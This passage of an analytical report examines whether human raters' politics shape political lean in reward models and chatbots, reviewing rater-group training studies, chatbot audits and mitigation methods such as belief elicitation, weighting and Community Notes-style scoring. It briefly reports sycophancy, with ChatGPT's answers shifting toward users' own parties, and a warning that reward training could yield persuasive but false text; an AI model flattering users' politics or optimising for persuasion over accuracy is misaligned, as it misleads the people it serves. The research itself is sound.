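The reward models that Fulay and colleagues trained on truth data provide better evidence on politics. Their political lean usually changed with the size of the underlying model even though the training data stayed the same, so something about the underlying model must have affected it. Christian and colleagues also found that the difference between "Freedom" and "Love" grew with the size of the language models. Larger models may absorb more of the associations in their training text, including political ones.

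However, pretraining is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Fulay and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues, which found that language models tended to lean further right before post-training than after it. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six finished chatbots leaned left on political questionnaires. Something in post-training seems to push models left, and raters' politics are one possible cause.

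The controlled experiment does not rule this out. The Llama and Gemma models became more alike as they learned from the same comparisons, so the comparisons were changing their scores. The number of comparisons needed to change a political lean is unknown. Because political comparisons are scarce, the reward model would have to generalise from a few examples, and pretraining could strongly influence how it did so.

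### Training models on one group's ratings

The most direct way to measure the raters' influence is to train the same model on different groups' ratings and compare the results. Pofcher and colleagues did this with their labels for YouTube comments about LGBTQ subjects, training one copy of Llama 3 on Democrats' labels, one on Republicans' and one on independents'. They then used each copy to classify 50,000 new comments from each of three news channels.

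The Democratic and independent copies agreed with each other fairly well (kappa 0.67), and the Republican copy agreed less with both (0.57). The raters had shown the same pattern, so some of their political differences had carried over to comments that none of them had seen. For instance, one new comment compared transphobia to a fear of heights or spiders and said it was nothing to be ashamed of. The Republican copy classified this comment as positive towards LGBTQ people, while the other two classified it as negative.

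The three copies agreed with one another more than the raters had, probably because training averages out individual raters' quirks. Some of the remaining difference between the copies could be chance. The researchers didn't train a second copy on other Democrats' labels, which would have shown how much two copies differ when their raters belong to the same party.

The study's printed guidelines contain detailed criteria with examples, but no instruction to be neutral. They class a call to limit marriage to a man and a woman as unsupportive. If the raters worked from these guidelines, fairly specific rules didn't keep their political differences out of the models.

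The models were also closer to Democrats before this training began. GPT-4o mini, which had not been trained on any of the labels, matched 60% of the Democrats' labels and 55% of the Republicans'. Llama 3 and Mistral showed similar differences. A model trained on labels from an evenly split group of raters might therefore still lean left.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, used a method closer to the way companies train chatbots. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate AI answers to prompts about gender for toxicity, helpfulness, stereotyping, sensitivity and emotional awareness. An uncensored model wrote the answers, sometimes after being told to reply as a Republican voter or as someone who believes in patriarchy.

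Conservatives rated the answers as more emotionally aware than liberals did. The researchers used DPO to train seven language models separately on each group's ratings of emotional awareness, with equal numbers of ratings from each group. Across the seven models, the versions trained on liberals' ratings scored about five percentage points higher on this quality than those trained on conservatives' ratings, which is a small difference.

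The scores came from GPT-4o mini, which agreed with human experts 85% of the time. If its judgments of emotional awareness are closer to liberals' than to conservatives', the test would favor the models trained on liberals' ratings. Pofcher and colleagues' results make that plausible, although their task was different.

This study gives some evidence on whether raters' politics can spread through apolitical judgements. Training on liberals' ratings of emotional awareness didn't significantly change how toxic the models' answers were, so it seems to have affected only the quality that people rated. But the researchers didn't test whether the models' answers about taxes or immigration had changed, and they could have missed a small change in toxicity.

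Ali and colleagues gave raters a definition of each quality but didn't tell them to set their politics aside. Raters on the same political side also disagreed a great deal. For toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives. The "liberal ratings" used to train a model therefore cover a wide range of opinions, as do the conservative ones, and the two sets differ on average.

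The raters for the Polish emotion model in *High Risk of Political Bias in Black Box Emotion Inference Models* did receive a mild neutrality instruction, but the model's scores still varied with the politician named in a sentence. This is the closest thing to a documented case of raters' politics affecting a model despite such an instruction. However, it is weaker evidence about the cause, because the researchers had no matching model trained on raters with different politics.

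### How much of the lean comes from the raters?

Two reward models would be enough to answer this for a particular company. The company would train one on its actual ratings and another on the same comparisons, with left-leaning and right-leaning raters counting equally. The share of the lean that comes from the political make-up of its pool would be

$$\text{raters' share} = \frac{S_{\text{pool}} - S_{\text{balanced}}}{S_{\text{pool}}}$$

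where $S_{\text{pool}}$ is the first model's score gap between left-leaning and right-leaning statements, and $S_{\text{balanced}}$ is the second model's. If the gaps were 0.60 and 0.40, the make-up of the pool would account for a third of the lean. Pretraining, the choice of answers and any correlation with truth would have to explain most of the rest.

None of these studies made that comparison, but a rough calculation shows how much of the 0.60 gap on the minimum wage the raters' politics could explain. It assumes that liberals chose the left-leaning answer 70% of the time and conservatives 30%. If liberals outnumbered conservatives by about two to one, as in the group that Sap and colleagues recruited, their ratings would produce a gap of about 0.27, a little under half the total. A pool that was 80% liberal would produce a gap of 0.49, or about four-fifths of the total, and an evenly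 split pool would produce no gap.

Raters could account for anything from none to most of the reward models' political lean, depending on facts about the rater pool that outsiders don't have. They probably contributed something, because models trained on different groups' ratings differ. But they are unlikely to be the only cause, since the models trained on truth data leaned left without their ratings.

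Even if raters caused a large share of the lean, that wouldn't show that neutrality instructions fail, because the lean could come from raters who were free to use their own judgement. Anthropic's early data on helpfulness and harmlessness is one of the standard sets used to train open reward models, and the company mostly let its raters interpret the two words for themselves.

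## What can political audits of finished chatbots say about the raters?

Anyone can ask a finished chatbot political questions, even if its reward model is private. Researchers, journalists and the companies themselves have all done so, and audits based on American politics have mostly found that chatbots lean left. One way to connect that lean to the raters is to compare a model before and after post-training. The earlier version has learned only from existing text. If the later version leans further left, something in post-training must have caused the difference, and raters' judgements are one part of post-training.

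### Early comparisons

The 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues found such a shift to the left. The following year, Rozado trained models on deliberately slanted material and measured how far their politics shifted. Mind Matters (2024) quotes Rozado's conclusion that this took only modest computing power and "a low volume of customized training data". That makes it more plausible that raters matter, even though political comparisons are scarce in ordinary preference data. But Rozado chose the material for its slant, so the experiment shows that post-training can shift a model's politics, not whether any company's raters have done so.

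Rozado's tests of companies' own models gave untidier results. Of three Meta models, according to *How Chatbots became Political*, one came out as "Establishment Liberal" and another as "Ambivalent Right". Two OpenAI models also landed in different categories. If a company's raters had a settled lean that carried through to its products, its models should probably have landed closer together. (Meta may have used different raters for different models, or none for some of them.)

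### When the test forces a choice

Many of these audits used forced-choice tests, political questionnaires that require a model to agree or disagree with each statement. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, gives the example of a statement that the government should regulate corporations more. A chatbot that would normally set out both sides has to pick one, and the test counts its answer as a political position. Tam argues that this format may explain the left lean found in earlier studies. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) makes a related objection, that multiple-choice questions cover only a narrow range of everyday use.

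Forcing a choice can also make a slight tendency look like a total one. Suppose a model is 52% likely to pick the left-leaning option on every question. If the auditor records only the model's most likely answer to each question, the model scores 100% left, the same as one that is 99% likely to pick that option.

Convovo, a research studio led by a Cornell professor, got results almost this extreme in a study of the 2026 midterm elections. It asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races and ordered them to name one candidate without hedging. GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97% of its answers and Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report. OpenAI objected that the researchers had used its developer interface, and that this does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

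Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) tested ChatGPT itself that autumn, through people's own accounts and without instructing it to choose. CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports that only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation.

The forced answers are still informative because both models got the same question and answered in opposite directions, which the format can't explain. The difference could come from training or from the models' web searches. In 39% of Grok's answers, the search results included a Christian conservative voter guide, which raters had nothing to do with.

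### Llama before and after post-training

Tam avoided forced choices by using unfinished sentences, such as "Abortion access in America should be...". Tam tested two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. The base version was trained only to predict text, and the Instruct version also went through post-training. Tam gave both the same 84 prompts, some about politics and others about subjects such as how to cook a steak.

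To measure partisanship inside the model, Tam used a probe, a simple classifier applied to the numbers a model computes while it processes text. Tam had fitted the probe to 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, so that Republican tweets tended to get positive scores and Democratic tweets negative ones. The standard deviation of the scores on the 84 prompts was 0.235 for the base version and 0.07 for the Instruct version.

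The text changed as well. The base version continued the sentence about abortion with "a right, not a privilege", but wrote that Medicare for All would "be a disaster for the American people". The Instruct version called abortion a complex and sensitive topic and began listing arguments. It described Medicare for All as a proposal for universal coverage. The two versions gave similar advice about steak.

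The base version sometimes favored the left and sometimes the right, and post-training made it balanced, so in this case post-training did not turn a neutral model into a left-leaning one. Tam points out that this is compatible with the older findings, because a model can write balanced text when it can answer freely and still lean left when a test makes it choose.

The probe could still tell the two parties' tweets apart very well from the Instruct version's internal representations. Tam concludes that post-training taught the model not to express partisanship without removing the partisan information it had learned. Some of that information is useful, since a chatbot needs it to describe both parties' arguments fairly. But because it can remain after post-training, balanced answers don't prove that a model has learned nothing partisan, from raters or from anything else.

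The Instruct version's text was balanced, but its average score was 0.169, on the Republican side. An auditor who saw only the scores might have wrongly concluded that Meta's raters were slightly conservative. Tam traced about two-thirds of the score to a constant that came from the congressional tweets used in the analysis. Part of the rest came from the model's formal, itemised style, which Republicans had used more often in those tweets.

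The study covers one small model, last updated in 2024. Because Tam fitted the probe to the Instruct version, the base version's scores can't be read as Democratic or Republican, and the comparison of the two spreads is less reliable than it looks. The comparison of the texts doesn't use the probe, but it depends on Tam's own reading of them.

Tam also compared only the beginning and end of post-training. In between, over several rounds, Meta trained Llama on example answers, selected the best of the model's own answers, and used DPO. The change could have come from raters who liked balanced answers or from the example answers.

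### Where recent chatbots stand

Audits of newer models differ on which ones lean and by how much. In June 2026 The Washington Post asked six models more than two dozen political questions and told them to answer in no more than 30 words. A reporter then sorted the answers by whether they gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 7%, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

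The 30-word limit left little room for a second side, but it didn't force the other models to choose one, since Gemini included both sides 93% of the time. Anthropic replied that Claude generally has more space for context, and OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings.

The right-wing platform Gab says it built its model Arya on conservative principles, but in testing Arya gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. Gab's own raters, if it had any, are unlikely to have wanted this. The Decoder suggests that Grok, which also gave more left-leaning answers than right-leaning ones, may have learned from other chatbots' outputs. If that happens, one company's raters can influence another company's chatbot without seeing its answers.

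Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, gave models more room. Before Sweden's September 2026 election, they asked six models for essays, speeches, social media posts and other texts in Swedish about 107 policy proposals, such as adopting the euro. They combined each proposal with 77 writing tasks and worded each request in three ways: neutrally, as a good idea and as a bad idea. That made 148,302 requests, and another AI model sorted the resulting texts from wholly in favour to wholly against. (The researchers had not yet finished checking its work against human judgements.)

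When the wording was neutral, GPT wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 proposals, more than any other model. Grok did so on only 9, and its texts were to the right of the others' on several questions about migration, crime and gender. For example, they usually supported making health and school staff report undocumented migrants, while the other five models' positions averaged close to neutral.

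Bruinsma and colleagues also compared the texts with the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. The centre-left Social Democrats were numerically closest to all six models, but no model was significantly closer to one party than to another. Even a perfectly balanced model would have a closest party under this method. It would score 0 on every proposal, on a scale from −2 to 2, while each party had to score at least 1 in either direction, so the party with the mildest opinions would be closest.

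Bruinsma and colleagues note that a similar study of American issues found every model closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. Support for publicly funded health care can be left-wing in one country and mainstream in another, so the same chatbot could lean left by American standards and be near the middle by Swedish ones, with no difference in its raters' politics.

Companies' own evaluations measure different things. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of requests, with the two requests in each pair approaching the same topic from opposing political perspectives. An AI grader checked whether the model had helped both sides with similar depth, engagement and evidence. A chatbot could do well on most of these pairs by writing equally good essays for both sides of issues such as raising the minimum wage, even if it favoured the increase whenever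 a user asked about the subject without naming a side.

The table compares the companies whose models appeared in all three audits. The first column shows Anthropic's even-handedness scores, the second the share of answers that gave only left-leaning arguments in The Washington Post's test, and the third the number of Swedish proposals on which at least half of a model's texts were balanced.

| Developer | Even-handedness, 2025 | Only left-leaning arguments, 2026 | Mostly balanced on Swedish proposals, 2026 |
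|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 89% | 80% | 77 of 107 |
| Anthropic | 94–95% | 43% | 31 of 107 |
| xAI | 96% | 40% | 9 of 107 |
| Google | 97% | 7% | 43 of 107 |

OpenAI's models look the most one-sided in the first two columns and the most balanced in the third. Different model versions could explain some of this, but both 2026 audits tested the same version of Grok. Answer length, language, the country's politics and the scoring method also varied. Researchers have to decide which of these leans to explain before they can estimate how much of it the raters caused.

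Anthropic's later scores are higher. The company's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. In October 2026 it reported 99% for its three Claude 5.5 models, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) by The Stochastic Parrot, an automated news site. The site could not find how many pairs Anthropic had used for the new figure or which model had graded them.

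OpenAI tested its models with about 500 questions on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The worst of the older models scored 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged liberal questions reduced the answers' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did.

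OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users show signs of political bias, but most answers to users have nothing to do with politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 5.75% of US conversations with Claude in one week of 2026 touched on politics, public policy or social issues. If 5% of ChatGPT's answers were political, up to 0.2% of those could be biased under OpenAI's estimate. That is still very low, and hard to reconcile with the 80% in the newspaper's test unless the two measure different things. OpenAI's grader checked answers of ordinary length for faults such as stating personal opinions or covering one side unfairly. It was also one of the company's own models, so it might have missed a lean that it shared with the models it graded.

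### Who is asking, and who is judging

CITP's audit shows that ChatGPT's slant depends partly on the user. In the last days before the midterms, 160 Americans in five states with competitive Senate races asked ChatGPT a set of political questions from their own accounts. They asked each question twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, scored every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to 3 (favours the Republican side), with no indication of whether memory was on.

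With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, or a little less than a tenth of a point. The effect is small, and CITP calls the analysis preliminary. But a lean in the pool of raters can't explain the shift, because its direction depended on the user's party and turning memory on or off doesn't retrain the model. Raters could still have contributed if they taught the model sycophancy by rewarding answers they agreed with. An audit that used a fresh account would miss the shift.

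Some researchers ask the public, rather than AI models, to judge slant. Researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford asked a nationally representative sample of 10,000 Americans whether older models' answers seemed slanted. Andrew Hall, one of the researchers, told Schaul that people preferred neutral answers even to ones that matched their party's views. The PARETO ratings described earlier were slightly less encouraging, since people on each side gave the highest approval to the answer that argued for their own position.

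In both studies, though, people on both sides thought well of balanced answers. Raters may share this preference, which matters for the before-and-after argument. If they do, and the answers they compare include balanced ones, even a politically lopsided pool of raters could make a chatbot more balanced. Llama's change is what one would expect in that case, but it doesn't show that raters' preference for balance was the cause.

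### What else post-training adds

A before-and-after audit measures the combined effect of everything in post-training. As a simplification,

$$L_{\text{after}} - L_{\text{before}} = E + H + A + R$$

where *L* is the model's lean, *E* is the effect of written example answers, *H* of human ratings, *A* of AI ratings and *R* of rules that the company trains in directly. The audit gives the total on the left and none of the four terms on the right. If a model moves 10 points to the left, human ratings might account for all 10. They might also have pulled it 5 points to the right while the examples pulled it 15 to the left. If it doesn't move at all, the raters could have added 10 points that the company's rules then removed. (In a real model the effects probably interact instead of simply adding up.)

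OpenAI's contractors wrote example answers for InstructGPT before they ranked any. Their politics could have reached the model through those examples, and a neutrality instruction that covered only their rankings would not have prevented that.

Anthropic's methods show how a chatbot can become balanced whatever its raters' politics. In what it calls character training, Anthropic rewards Claude for answers that fit a list of written traits, one of which is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as either conservative or liberal. Anthropic also puts neutrality instructions in Claude's system prompt, the text the model receives before every conversation on Claude.ai, and says these can make a substantial difference. Claude's high scores for even-handedness are therefore compatible with left-leaning raters, right-leaning raters or an even mixture.

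A company can also create a political lean in its chatbot on purpose. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found little change overall as politics shifted in Washington, with Grok the one notable exception. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Moa Johansson, a researcher on the Swedish study, links Grok's answers to Elon Musk's stated wish for the model to reflect his views.

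The human ratings might still have carried such a lean into the model. xAI told its tutors to look out for "woke ideology", and a left-leaning tutor who followed that direction would have helped move Grok to the right. So even if an auditor could show that human ratings caused a chatbot's lean, the raters might have been following their instructions rather than their own politics.

Auditing the model after each stage of post-training would narrow the possibilities. A company could save one copy just before it trains on preference data and another just after, then test both without a system prompt. The written examples and any rules the company added at other stages could not explain a difference between the two copies. The test still could not separate the raters' politics from the choice of answers they saw, the company's directions to them and any AI ratings mixed in with theirs.

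### Changing only the raters

To isolate the raters' influence, researchers would have to change only the raters. They could recruit left-leaning and right-leaning raters, give a random half of each group a neutrality instruction, and have all four resulting groups judge the same pairs of answers. They would then train four copies of one model, each on a different group's choices and without AI ratings, and ask all four the same open-ended political questions.

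Each copy would start with the same pretraining, written examples and company rules. Any lean from those sources would appear in all four copies and largely cancel out when researchers subtracted one copy's result from another's. The share of the raters' political influence that survived the instruction would be

$$\text{surviving share} = \frac{L_{\text{left, instructed}} - L_{\text{right, instructed}}}{L_{\text{left}} - L_{\text{right}}}$$

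where each *L* is the percentage of a copy's answers that lean left. Suppose the figures are 65% and 35% for the copies trained on uninstructed left-leaning and right-leaning raters, and 58% and 42% for the copies trained on instructed ones. The gap falls from 30 points to 16, so a little over half of the influence survives. (These numbers are invented.) Researchers would need to repeat the training with new raters from each group to allow for chance differences between copies.

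Pofcher et al. and Ali et al. have done part of this experiment by training separate models on different political groups' ratings. Neither team varied a neutrality instruction or measured how the resulting models answered open political questions. Even the full experiment would measure only how strongly raters can influence a chatbot. A company would also need to know its raters' politics to work out how much of its own chatbot's lean the raters caused.

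## What else can reduce the lean?

Besides telling raters to be neutral, a company can ask them a different question, change the mix of people it hires, correct their ratings afterwards or have an AI model do the rating. Researchers have tested some of these methods on people with known politics, but seldom on raters choosing between two chatbot answers.

### Asking what other people would say

*Reducing annotator bias by belief elicitation* (Jakobsen, Bjerre-Nielsen and Böhm, 2024) tested belief elicitation, which means asking raters how others would judge an item, on 810 Democrats and 780 Republicans. Participants read short statements on disputed subjects, such as the minimum wage and gun control, and rated their agreement, from 0 to 1, that each was an argument. They then estimated the other participants' average answer.

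In the first experiment, 1,260 people gave a range in which they expected the average of about 1,000 participants, half from each party, to fall. The main results cover four statements, two making a Democratic case and two a Republican one. On the Democratic statements, the two parties' median judgements differed by 0.15, but their median beliefs differed by only 0.02. On the Republican statements the gap fell from 0.14 to 0.01. A random half of the participants could earn a bonus for a narrow range that contained the true average, and this made no notable difference. (Payment had reduced partisan answers in the surveys about the economy.)

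The second experiment, with 330 people, tested whether these results came from participants putting the slider near the middle whenever they had to guess. It asked for separate estimates of what Democrats and Republicans would say. The two estimates moved in opposite directions, so participants were evidently thinking about two groups with different views. The gap shrank again, from 0.05 to 0.01 and from 0.10 to 0.01.

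Beliefs also varied less from person to person than judgements did, which helps when few people rate each item. Jakobsen and colleagues drew random samples of different sizes and compared each with the average judgement of all participants. With fewer than 19 raters per item, beliefs came closer to that average than judgements did. When every rater in the sample belonged to the same party, beliefs were closer with up to about 40 raters. Most datasets have between one and five raters per item, so belief elicitation could be useful to a company with a lopsided pool that can't easily recruit a better one.

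With more raters, plain judgements do better than beliefs, because beliefs contain an error that doesn't average out. Participants exaggerated how harshly Republicans would judge the Democratic statements. The average judgement of those statements was about 0.67, but the average belief was about 0.58. For the Republican statements, both averages were about 0.50. Asking for beliefs therefore almost closed the rating gap, but it marked down only the Democratic statements. The resulting data would lean right compared with what an evenly split group thought.

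The researchers chose statements that had shown a gap in a pilot study, and they didn't train a model on the results. The method also can't correct for a division the company hasn't thought to name, because raters have to know whose views they are estimating.

To adapt it to preference data, a company could ask, "Out of 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans, how many of each would choose Answer A?" The company would need to keep the percentages. If it asked only which answer most people would choose, and raters guessed correctly, a 54% preference in the population would become a unanimous one in the data. The question also works badly when most people are wrong about a fact, because a well-informed rater would have to predict that most people will choose the wrong answer.

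### Balancing and weighting the pool

Hiring equal numbers from each side removes the lean if the two sides' preferences mirror each other. A company can try to get the same result without hiring new raters by weighting the choices of those it has. If 80% of its raters lean left and the other 20% lean right, it counts each right-leaning rater's choice four times as heavily as a left-leaning rater's. If left-leaning raters choose Answer A 70% of the time and right-leaning raters choose it 30% of the time, weighting lowers the answer's share from 62% to 50%.

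This costs information. With weights $w$, the effective number of ratings is

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2}$$

so 100 ratings from this pool carry as much information as 64 equally weighted ones. The loss can be worse in a small pool. If there are 20 raters, four of them supply half the total weight, and their personal quirks come with it. A pool with nobody from one side can't be rescued by weighting at all.

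No one appears to have published a test of weighting preference data by raters' politics, so the case for it is mathematical. The company also has to choose a target, and neither equal weights nor weights based on each position's public support are obviously neutral. If 80% of the public supports a policy, equal weights give the other 20% as much influence as the majority. Stray and colleagues note that some developers may prefer to balance positions in proportion to how many people hold them.

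### Separating viewpoint from quality

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, uses a different correction. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the formula that predicts rater *u*'s rating of note *n*:

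$$r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, $i_u$ is the rater's generosity and $i_n$ is the note's broad appeal. The viewpoint factors $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the rater and the note on a spectrum that the algorithm infers from past ratings, and their product raises the prediction when both are on the same side. The algorithm fits as much of the ratings as it can with the viewpoint factors, so a note needs support from across the spectrum to get a high $i_n$.

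Li and Bakker (2026) found in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that the rater's factor aligns closely with political ideology, even though the algorithm isn't told who is on the left or the right. In their analysis of 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people, differences in raters' general generosity accounted for about 16% of the variation that remained after allowing for viewpoint, compared with about 2% for typical survey interviewers. This fits the suspicion that raters affect their data more than interviewers do, but only loosely, because volunteers choose which notes to rate and a generous rater is generous to both answers in a comparison.

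A developer could use the same idea in a reward model:

$$\ln\frac{P(u \text{ chooses A})}{P(u \text{ chooses B})} = (r_A - r_B) + f_u\,(v_A - v_B)$$

The $r$ terms are quality scores, and the $v$ terms are the answers' viewpoints. If $f_u$ is 1 for left-leaning raters and −1 for right-leaning ones in the same 80% left-leaning pool, a viewpoint difference of 0.85 explains all their choices, and the two answers have equal quality scores. If the company trains its chatbot on the quality scores alone, Answer A loses the 0.49 advantage that an ordinary reward model would give it.

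However, we can't tell from raters' choices where the middle of the spectrum is. If we move every rater half a point to the left, so that the two groups sit at 1.5 and −0.5, the same choices fit just as well with Answer B ahead by 0.42. Community Notes gets a single solution by penalising large values, some more heavily than others. A company that had recorded its raters' politics could set the midpoint deliberately, but it would have to defend its choice.

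Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out that once the Community Notes algorithm has accounted for ideology, it gives every rater equal influence over the estimate of quality, so careless or strategic raters can distort it. They propose adding a measure of how sensitive each person's ratings are to quality.

### Rewarding answers that both sides approve

A developer can go further and reward cross-party approval in training. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) took an early, related approach, using a reward model trained on about 10,400 pairwise preferences. Li and colleagues later proposed a version based on Community Notes, in which a reward model would predict how different types of rater would judge a note and combine the predictions into the note's $i_n$, which would serve as the reward.

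X's own notes system now includes a model trained on this kind of feedback. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes a custom version of Grok whose post-training used data on which notes people had found helpful. Another custom Grok predicts whether a draft will win approval, so the system can reject weak ones. In June 2026 the whole system wrote 41% of the notes proposed on X and 52% of the notes that earned enough support across viewpoints to appear publicly.

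Those figures show that AI-written text can win approval from people who usually disagree. They don't isolate the effect of the special training, because the system also uses an ordinary Grok model and several filters. It is also easier to agree on a short, sourced correction than on an answer about how much immigration a country should have. Other companies would probably need their own raters, since X forbids developers from training a foundation or frontier model on its content.

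Li and colleagues warn that such training might lead a model to settle on a bland style that offends nobody, or to write false notes that persuade everyone. Stray and colleagues, however, suggest that the need to satisfy opponents will encourage accuracy, presumably because each side is alert to the other's false claims. Miller and colleagues cite a study by Allen and colleagues, which found that 97% of the notes it examined on Covid-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. But people wrote those notes, and nobody had optimised them against a reward model, so the study doesn't rule out the risk that a trained model would write persuasive but false ones.

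The reward has to count how much each side approves of an answer, as well as how close the two sides' approval is. In the PARETO ratings, both sides approved of Grok's default answers about equally, but on 19 of the 20 issues, some other answer had higher approval from one side and no lower approval from the other. Grok's answers would still have scored well under a reward for equal approval alone. Rewarding the approval of the less satisfied side avoids this.

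Even then, the target can conflict with what users want. The balanced answers came closest to maximum equal approval on 60% of issues, but the people who disliked them complained more often about false balance. Measuring approval directly also takes many raters from each side for every answer, so Li and colleagues would have a reward model predict most of it.

### Swapping the political side

Mirrored pairs, which turn the "consider the opposite" question into an actual comparison, can help a company find raters who favour one side. Suppose a rater compares an answer for raising the minimum wage with an answer against it, and the first has better evidence. A few days later, the same rater sees a similar pair in which the answer against has better evidence. A rater who goes by politics will pick the same side both times instead of switching with the evidence.

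One mirrored pair is weak evidence of a lean, because anyone can make a mistake. Suppose a neutral rater picks the better-supported answer 85% of the time. That rater will choose the left-leaning answer both times in about 13% of mirrored pairs, and the right-leaning answer both times in another 13%. Suppose a left-leaning rater picks the better-supported answer 95% of the time when it leans left but only 60% of the time when it leans right. Those figures become 38% and 3%. Over 20 mirrored pairs, the left-leaning rater will choose the left-leaning answer both times in about eight pairs and the right-leaning answer both times in about one, while the neutral rater will do each in about three. That difference is clear enough to act on, but detecting it takes 40 comparisons per rater.

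A rater who always picks the more hedged answer would pass this test even if they ignored the evidence. The two halves of a pair may also differ in ways that matter, because the research on a higher minimum wage doesn't support both sides equally.

Researchers have so far applied mirrored prompts mainly to models. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) paired topics such as Obama with Reagan, and gun control with Second Amendment rights. AI judges gave each model one score for treating both sides in a similar tone and another for helping with both requests. Neither score is enough alone, because a uniformly cautious model can do well on tone, and a model that argues eagerly for whatever the user wants can do well on helpfulness.

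They then trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, on about 500 prompts for each goal. For tone, an AI judge compared each answer with a left-leaning and a right-leaning example and gave the highest reward to answers midway between them. The model's tone score rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its helpfulness score rose from 51.6% to 95.1%. GPT-5.5 scored 38.0% for tone and 76.3% for helpfulness on the same test.

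This is a large improvement from little data, and it required no human preference ratings. However, AI-written examples defined the midpoint. The researchers used one company's model as the judge in training and another company's model for the final scores. This guards against a quirk of either model, but not against a lean that both share.

### Replacing people with a written rule

Replacing human raters with AI raters that follow a written rule removes the human raters' politics, but the AI raters can have a political lean of their own. If one model judges every pair in a dataset, its errors don't average out as the errors of many independent people can.

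Party names are one known source of error. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* repeated the Austrian experiment with models from OpenAI and Meta. Attaching the Green Party's name to a statement made the models about 14 percentage points more likely to label it favourable to immigration, and the far-right Freedom Party's name made them about 17 points more likely to label it unfavourable. With the original study's statistical method, the Green label's effect was 46 points for the models and 22 for people. Meta's models gave almost identical labels in ten repeated runs, so asking them again would not have reduced the error.

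*Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) found a tendency that matters more for neutrality. Three small open models labelled 280 tweets about abortion as against, in favour or "none". They labelled between 28% and 44% of the tweets as against, compared with 67.5% in the dataset's human labels, because they labelled many strongly worded tweets as "none". An AI rater with this tendency could mistake a one-sided answer for a neutral one and reward it under a rule to favour no side.

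Rewording the prompt didn't solve the problem. The closest thing to a neutrality instruction was a prompt to act as a labelling function instead of a helpful assistant. With it, the share of tweets labelled "against" barely changed for one model (27.9% to 28.2%), fell for another (43.9% to 38.2%) and rose slightly for the third (43.9% to 47.1%). Language about safety and fairness made two of the three models undercount opposition more.

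A small correction to the model's output can do better than a prompt. Xia, Tang and Li (2026) found in *Ideology as a Problem* that a Qwen model labelled political tweets "Left" almost regardless of the human label. When they fitted an adjustment to a fifth of the human labels, the model's accuracy rose from 45% to 66%. But the adjustment moves the model towards the people who supplied the labels, so if they lean politically, the company is again letting raters' politics into its data.

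These were all small or old models, and the evidence on somewhat better ones is more encouraging. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) compared AI scores for the partisanship of 250 news segments with the average scores that people gave. For models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, the AI scores accounted for 82% to 84% of the variation in the human ones, even though earlier studies had reported that these models differed in political bias. So a model's answers to political questions may be a poor guide to how it labels text. But the AI scores could all be tilted slightly and still agree closely with the human ones on which segments are more partisan.

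AI raters don't seem to be a safe shortcut for belief elicitation either. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) reports that models asked to predict the views of Democrats and Republicans mostly placed both parties too far towards the extremes. The two errors would cancel in an average if they were equally large, but the human participants' errors about Republicans show that they may not be equal.

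A more promising approach breaks the rule into parts. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's constitution for Claude into 329 criteria and used 89 of them. An AI model scored each answer on every criterion, and the reward was a weighted sum of the scores. Liberal argument and conservative argument were separate criteria, so a developer could see whether the reward favoured one of them and change the weights. When the researchers raised the weight on conservative argument and lowered the weight on liberal argument by the same amount, three models' answers moved to the right, even on topics left out of training.

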